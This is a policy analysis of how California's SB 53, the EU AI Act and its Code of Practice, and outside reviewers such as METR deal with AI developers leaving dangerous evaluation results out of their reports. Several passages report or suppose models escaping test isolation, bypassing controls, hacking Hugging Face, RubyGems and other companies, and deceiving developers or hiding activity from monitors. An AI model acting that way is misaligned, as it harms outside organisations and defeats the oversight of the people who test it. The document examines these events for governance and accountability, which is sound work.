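SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to test a model for critical harms before release, keep the results and hire an outside auditor. The attorney general could have asked for unredacted records. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

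The new bill was much narrower from the start, and legislators cut it back further in 2025. According to the committee's analysis, they did so to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
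| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Critical safety incidents | More events without actual harm | Mostly events that cause harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Losing the audits probably matters most for selective disclosure. An auditor with access to a developer's records could have looked for tests that the developer left out of its reports, which outsiders can't do. Removing contractors also matters, because some people who test models for dangerous abilities are not employees of the developer.

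### A checkpoint that nobody releases

Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint partway through training and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If the developer then changes the training and never releases that checkpoint, it doesn't have to publish a report, because it hasn't deployed the checkpoint. It can also give the checkpoint to outside testers, since access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" a model doesn't count as deployment. A developer could probably use the same exception to test private variants on Chatbot Arena.

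The Office of Emergency Services may not hear about the result either. Developers must send it summaries about internal use, a term SB 53 doesn't define. If employees did nothing with the checkpoint except test it, the developer could argue that nobody had used it.

The checkpoint may not be a frontier model yet. If the whole training run takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a checkpoint a quarter of the way through has used 0.75 × 10²⁶, which is below the threshold. But a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model, so a court might treat the model as covered from the start.

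The most important uncertainty is whether an early checkpoint counts as the same model as the finished one. When a developer releases the finished model, its report must summarize assessments of the risk "from the frontier model", and SB 53 doesn't settle whether that covers tests on the checkpoint. A cautious developer would include the early result, because it suggests what the finished model might do if someone got past its safeguards, but a less cautious one would report only the tests on the final version. SB 53 requires developers to keep what they redact from published documents, but not results they never put in a document, so there may be no record to check later.

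### A bad result during internal use

Suppose engineers have spent months using an unreleased model to write code, and a risk assessment shows that the model could attack outside systems from inside the developer's network without being asked.

​ A large developer clearly owes the Office a summary of this assessment. The public has no right to see it.

A result from early January might not reach the Office until the end of March, or later if the developer has chosen a longer schedule. SB 53 doesn't set out a way for the Office to reject a schedule as unreasonable. The law also doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs, so a summary may contain very little. The Office must review incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't expressly require it to review these summaries.

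The duty also covers only risks that result from internal use. If an assessment finds that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might argue that the duty doesn't apply because its own vetted employees won't make one. On that reading, the finding would appear in the public report if the company released the model, but would otherwise go unreported. The developer has to summarize only the assessments it makes. Its framework must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use, so it can't ignore them entirely, but it decides how often to do so.

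One argument for keeping these reports confidential is that a public report of an alarming ability could prompt rivals to speed up, as in Ding's model of hazard warnings. A developer also has less to lose by telling only the state.

### A test by a foreign affiliate

The drug trial rules depend partly on where a trial takes place, but SB 53 has no such condition for evaluations. If a California developer's framework calls for a bioweapons evaluation and the developer's London subsidiary runs it, the result still belongs in the transparency report.

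The law's reach is less clear if the subsidiary runs the test on its own initiative. SB 53 mentions affiliates only in adding up revenue, and its duty to report assessments covers those carried out under the developer's framework. The developer could argue that a subsidiary's independent research falls outside that duty. Unlike EPA's guidance on chemicals, SB 53 doesn't explain when a company has obtained information. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it, but the law doesn't specify whether a discovery by someone at an affiliate counts.

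A developer might also give an unreleased model to a sister company abroad for everyday work. If the sister company is a "third party", sharing the model counts as deployment and requires a public report. Otherwise, the work is presumably internal use and requires at most a confidential summary. SB 53 doesn't define "third party", and a developer that wanted to avoid publicity would naturally call the work internal.

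If the foreign affiliate trains the model itself, it is the frontier developer. SB 53 counts the whole group's revenue, so a rich company can't escape the stricter duties by moving its training to a small subsidiary. But the law doesn't specify what connection to California a developer must have, so a foreign laboratory with no office or customers in the state could dispute whether the law binds it.

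### A dangerous act that harms nobody

Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment during an evaluation, reaches another company's server and stops there, harming no one. The developer must report this to the Office only if the model deceived the developer to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model got out through an unsecured route without deceiving anyone, there may be nothing to report.

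The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. If a model hid its activity from the developer's monitors during a cybersecurity test, the developer might still have to report it, because the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. But SB 53 doesn't define deception, and it leaves the developer to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

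Even an event that does some harm may not qualify. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when they bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

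The damage was to computer systems, so the categories that require death or injury don't fit. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk arguably applies, but the text is unclear on whether the harm itself must reach 50 victims or $1 billion. If that category doesn't apply, the duty to report would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI or only broken through its controls.

Other US laws don't fill this gap. As Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of certain personal data breaches. But a company that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if there was no breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. Anthropic has reported that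 some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, which suggests that developers sometimes disclose such events anyway.

### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

Because SB 53 makes developers follow their own frameworks, anyone can compare a framework with later reports. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has done this for several OpenAI models and accused the company of breaking the law. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

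The earlier dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for judging dangerous abilities. The Midas Project argued that the rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

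OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group listed among the bill's sponsors as Encode Justice, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

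OpenAI explained its reading of the wording in the same document that announced the result. Even if that reading is right, it would have been more convincing if OpenAI had clarified the wording before it knew the model's score.

The later dispute is about missing results. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the framework's promise to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

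OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. It answered that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This defense is reasonable where the two frameworks cover the same dangers, but weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI didn't ignore the subject, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). But readers can't tell which tier the company thought Astra belonged in.

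OpenAI has few defenses under SB 53 on this point. If it assigned the tiers but didn't publish them, it left the results of a required assessment out of its transparency reports. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow its own framework. Its best argument, which no court has ruled on, is that the Preparedness assessments count as assessments under both frameworks. If OpenAI lost and each of the three reports counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

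### Why this isn't quite outcome switching

OpenAI promised one set of ratings and published a different set, without saying why in its reports. This looks a lot like outcome switching in medicine.

But OpenAI had used the Preparedness Framework for years, so it didn't invent that measure after seeing Astra's results. Researchers who switch outcomes to promote a drug choose ones that make it look better, whereas *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the most serious level for cybersecurity. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is even less like outcome switching, because it concerned missing safeguards rather than a missing result.

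A framework is also much less precise than a trial's registered plan, because it names broad kinds of danger but needn't specify the exact tests. A developer could follow its framework fully and still choose among several tests of the same ability after seeing the scores.

SB 53 also leaves room for a developer to change its framework after seeing a test result. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could get a bad result, change the framework and release the model within days, and readers might spend a month comparing the report with a framework that no longer applied. The required explanation would eventually reveal the change, which is more than many medical journals insist on, but the model would already be in use.

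### What the attorney general has done

In February, the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. After the attack on Hugging Face, Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

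California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

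The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the penalty section of SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws, so the case could still involve a breach of SB 53. But the opening allegations are about the attack, not missing risk tiers, and the case may do little to settle what a transparency report must contain.

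If OpenAI is right about when it learned of the attack, a stricter reporting deadline would not have produced an earlier warning, because a developer can't report an incident before noticing it. SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it.

### Other states and the next version of the law

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois's law follows the same general model as California's. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".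 But New York's bill lacked California's public transparency reports and employee protections. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature agreed to cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline, which helps only if an event counts as an incident under the law.

How well these laws work will depend partly on choices that officials have yet to make. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, identifies three for California: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. More detailed frameworks would make disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex easier to resolve. The report also urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Because legislators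 removed audits from SB 53, the law relies more on trust than on verification.

The politics have shifted since 2025. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it a month after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). California has also passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

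On November 18, 2026, Newsom's administration proposed going further, as set out in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline standards for developers, expand incident reporting, and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Testing during training could reach checkpoints that the developer never releases, if the testers had to give their results to someone other than the developer.

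## The EU AI Act's reach over testing before release and abroad

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. *Article 2* includes companies based outside Europe and sets no condition on where they train or test the model. A developer that trains a model in Texas and tests it in Singapore comes under the Act when it first offers the model in the EU. As with the conditions on foreign drug trials, the EU's power comes from companies wanting to sell there. But Article 2 also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when developers run many of their most important evaluations.

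### Duties and powers

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A checkpoint trained with 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations would be below California's threshold but 7.5 times the EU's. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can add other models, for example because of how many users they have.

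A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore find out about a model during training, but the notification doesn't list the tests.

Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties began in August 2025. According to EUbusiness, developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

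The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict access to the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

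### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research, so a developer that plans to sell its model can't easily rely on it. Article 2(8) is much broader and excludes any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 2*, also leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, left both exclusions unchanged.

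Under a literal reading of these provisions, a developer that discovered an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a virus would have no obligations to the EU until the model went on sale.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its 2025 guidelines aren't binding, but it will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the same developer later does to the model is part of that model's life and never creates a new model. The Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of that run until they retire the model.

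The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Article 2(8) excludes activities, but not the information they produce. A developer may be free to run its early tests as it likes and still have to report the results once it sells the model, because they are evidence of the model's risks. The readings do conflict over duties that would apply before release, such as reporting an incident that happens during a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts haven't agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing, since the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market.

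The notification rule supports the Commission's position. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will reach the threshold, which can be well before release. This would make little sense if the Act did not cover models until they went on sale.

The guidelines would also limit how long the exclusion lasts. If every later version counts as the same model, a developer that has released one version can't claim to be testing the next one before the model reaches the market. Only a new pre-training run would bring the exclusion back. This seems to follow from the guidelines, but a court might not accept it.

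### What a Model Report must contain

The Act doesn't spell out in detail how to meet Article 55. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), does in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary.

A developer that signs must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send most of the report up to 15 business days late, but the explanation of why the risks are acceptable is still due on time.

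The developer must assess at least the four categories of danger that OpenAI later used in its Frontier Governance Framework, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and explain how the testers ran and scored each evaluation and how they brought out the model's abilities. Where human scores exist, it must compare the model's scores with them, which Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the developer can't pick reassuring ones. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

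A developer can't satisfy the Code by reporting only on a version with safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. Testers must also try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as people who might misuse the model would. Letting a model use more computing power on each answer can be a reason to update the report, so a developer would have to consider whether an update is needed before releasing something like GPT-5.4 Pro.

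The weak point is the word "relevant", because the developer decides which results are relevant and doesn't have to list the ones it left out.

The Code gives the AI Office some help finding missing results, because each developer must name in advance the "trigger points" at which it will run lighter tests during development. Suppose a developer promises a test every time its training computation doubles, starting from 10²⁵ operations. A run of 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations includes five doublings, so the AI Office could ask for five results and notice if it got only four. The trigger points would work as a small registry of planned tests, though these can be simple automated ones.

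The developer must also keep a detailed description of the evaluations it conducts under the Code, including their results, for at least ten years after the model's release. California has no such requirement for results that a developer never put in a document. But a developer in the EU could argue that an exploratory test was research and not an evaluation under the Code.

Bad results after release are harder to keep from the AI Office than from the public in California. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

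### Models similar to one already judged safe

OpenAI argued in 2025 that GPT-4.1 didn't need its own system card because it wasn't a frontier model. The Code accepts a stricter version of this argument. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
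- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The condition on safeguards rules out a model that is less capable but much more likely to answer dangerous requests. The developer must also justify the comparison in a Model Report. In return, it can skip the external evaluators, the six-monthly updates and the public summary.

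The reference model may not have been assessed much itself. Any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Small differences could also add up. The Code lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. If each new model scores two points higher than the last and then becomes the reference for the next, the tenth will score 20 points above the original. The Code doesn't expressly forbid this, although each model would need a full risk assessment before it could serve as a reference.

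### Internal use, external evaluators and the public

Developers that sign the Code promise to continue using a model internally only if they judge its risks acceptable. But they don't have to provide a Model Report until they put the model on the market. The report must describe how they have used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. If they never release the model, they don't have to write a report, whereas California receives regular confidential summaries about internal use.

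According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act covers internal use of a model in processes that are essential to a product or service for other people, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens every question from a chatbot's European customers would probably count. It is less clear whether a model that writes code for the developer's engineers is essential, since they could presumably write the same code more slowly without it.

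Independent external evaluators must also test the model before release. A developer can go without them if the model is similarly safe, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. Samwald and colleagues suggest a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. The evaluators can't depend financially on the developer, and they keep control over publishing their findings. The developer's own report must include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

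The AI Office sees the whole Model Report, apart from anything that national security laws require the developer to remove. The public may see very little, because developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can take out sensitive commercial information. The Oxford researchers could count missing drug trial results because the registry was public, but nobody outside the AI Office could do the same with Model Reports.

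### Who signed the Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't free Meta from Article 55. Developers that don't sign must tell the AI Office how they intend to comply, but they haven't promised random samples, trigger points or external evaluators. Even for developers that sign, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that they have obeyed the Act.

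### Enforcement since August 2026

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 companies received them, and developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, or about one for each company, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help it learn of tests that no document mentions.

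OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about the summer's incidents, in which their models escaped from tests and hacked other organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

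These cases may settle how far the research exclusion goes. Some lawyers think it exempts testing from the Act. Article 2(8) says the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data. A model that accidentally escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers has acted in the real world, but its escape doesn't fit that definition well.

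The Commission's guidelines give it a better argument, because under them the duty to assess risks already applies during development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's argument would be stronger still if any of the models involved was a new version of one already on the EU market.

An earlier incident suggests that the Commission is willing to apply the Act to testing. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't file a report the Act required. If the Act required one, the duty to report incidents applied during that test. Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved.

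The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. After the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### A model never offered in Europe

Suppose a laboratory in Singapore trains a model well above the threshold, finds that it can help a novice make a virus, and sells the model only in Asia. If the laboratory sells nothing in Europe, it has no duty under the Act to notify the Commission, write a Model Report or answer questions about the test, because those duties depend on placing a model on the EU market. A virus made with the model's help could still spread to Europe.

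The Code reaches slightly further if the laboratory has signed it and sells a different model in the EU. When assessing that model, the laboratory must take into account what it knows about "similar" models, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also describe in general terms how its planned, more advanced models may differ from the current one. But models count as similar only if their abilities are materially similar. The laboratory can therefore argue that test results from a much more capable unreleased model have little bearing on the one it sells, which makes the most alarming results the easiest to leave out.

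### A model offered a year after its worst result

Suppose instead that a Californian developer gets the same result from a checkpoint in January 2026. It spends a year training the model to refuse dangerous requests, then offers it in the EU in January 2027. The developer has signed the Code.

On the Commission's reading, the checkpoint and the finished product are the same model, so the Model Report should include the old result if it is relevant. The developer might reply that a year of further training has made the result obsolete. That argument is weak if the training only taught the model to refuse, because the developer must also assess what the model can do without its safeguards, and a new assessment would probably be just as alarming. The argument is stronger if the developer removed the dangerous knowledge, but the AI Office would still want to compare the old and new results,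 because knowledge that seems to be gone sometimes returns after a little more training. The Code doesn't settle whether the developer must supply both.

If the developer had abandoned the model and started a new pre-training run, the January result would be about a different model and would matter only if the two models were similar.

Even a developer that reports everything might not tell the AI Office about the result until a year after the test, and the developer's staff could have been using the model throughout. The AI Office would have known from the notification that the model existed. If the Commission's reading of the Act is right, the AI Office could have asked for the test results during that year, but under the literal reading it would have had to wait for the release.

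## Outside reviewers with access to a developer's internal results

Reviewers working inside a company can see test results before the model's release. AI developers' internal tests have no public list like the drug trial registry, so the closest thing to a compliance audit is a review by outsiders the developer lets in. The main recent example is work done at Anthropic in autumn 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

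### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can test for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time from August 12 to October 29, and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

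METR's team saw much more than a model report contains. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It includes training metrics, the computing power Anthropic used for different kinds of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when models had become available to most employees. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that those dates put models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it did.

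METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When the team included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index rated Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep.

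Most of the team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from an earlier figure of about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress with one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared. A reporting rule that covered only released models would have left out some of the best evidence of acceleration.

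### Two versions of the August report

In August Anthropic published a risk report on its models. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

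The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if the company both observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold, but a reader of the private one would have known it might already be above it.

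In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best guess, so this is a mild case of selective disclosure, much like reporting a narrow pass only as a pass. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders could have learned of the difference between the two versions only through someone who had read both.

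### Running tests, checking tests and looking for missing ones

An outside reviewer can run its own tests, check the tests that the developer ran, or check whether the developer's list of tests is complete. These tasks need different kinds of access.

To run its own tests, a reviewer needs the model, enough time and preferably a version without safeguards. METR neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models for the autumn assessment. Shortly before, it had done some testing for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 ahead of that model's release (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave it access for ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible. METR used a few tasks, including one that required the model to carry out open-ended research and write a report, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

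Checking a developer's tests requires the results and the methods behind them. Most of METR's work in the autumn was this kind of checking. It took Anthropic's scores, redid the analysis under different assumptions and asked staff how to interpret the results. It had also checked Anthropic's February risk report, but judged it less favorably. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

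| METR's work | Its own tests | What Anthropic supplied | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | A few, over ten business days | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | None | The internal version of the August risk report | Could redact it or veto publication, but did neither |
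| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | None on unreleased models | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did |

For selective disclosure, a reviewer's most important task is to check that the results are complete. METR's autumn assessment instead estimated the speed of research, which required good data but not a list of every test. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. In its review of the February report, METR noted that the company had relied heavily on unpublished evidence but did not judge whether leaving it out was appropriate.

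To check for missing tests, a reviewer would need records that the developer keeps for some other purpose, such as logs of the jobs its computers ran. Suppose the logs show 10,000 evaluation jobs in a year, and the reviewer picks 50 at random and looks for them on the developer's list of tests. If 5% of the jobs are missing from the list, the chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the developer left out only one job, the chance is 0.5%. A random sample of this size would probably reveal that a developer often omits tests, but it would almost certainly miss a single omitted test with an alarming result. The logs also wouldn't include a test that another company ran on its own computers.

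Interviews could help reviewers find an undisclosed test, and so could exploring the developer's systems. Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Reviewers with such access might come across a test that nobody had mentioned to them, which can't happen if they see only the files they ask for.

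Still, these reviews depend on the developer's goodwill. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. A developer that hides a test from a reviewer it invited usually faces no penalty like the fines behind the EPA's amnesty.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that AI companies respond to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard by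 the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

The team judged that 179 findings met its criteria for significant risk. For each one, it looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. It counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and linked it to the finding. The team found none for 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

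Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of problems counted as having no response. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not responding, and so would one that announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. Companies have ordinary reasons to do both, since a public response draws attention to the flaw. The study also had to rely on published reports, so it can't show how companies respond to findings that evaluators give them in private. Companies might respond better to those, because they can fix the problem before release, or worse, because nobody outside is watching.

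The study shows that the public usually can't tell whether a company fixed a problem. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, transportation and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes could make companies respond more consistently. A reviewer inside the company could do some of this by returning a few months later to check what had changed.

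### Testing by governments before release

Government testers may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators don't, but in the US and the UK they have also depended on developers' cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the US institute and its UK counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, worked together to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

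The institutes could test only the model versions that the developers supplied. The testers cautioned that they had limited time. They shared their findings with the developers and then published their own reports. Neither institute could demand an earlier checkpoint or delay the release.

The review that the US government set up in June 2026 is voluntary too. If officials want six weeks for testing, a version of the model without safeguards, or the right to publish everything, a developer that dislikes those terms can release its model without the review. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a broader pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge can still leave the company to decide what they see.

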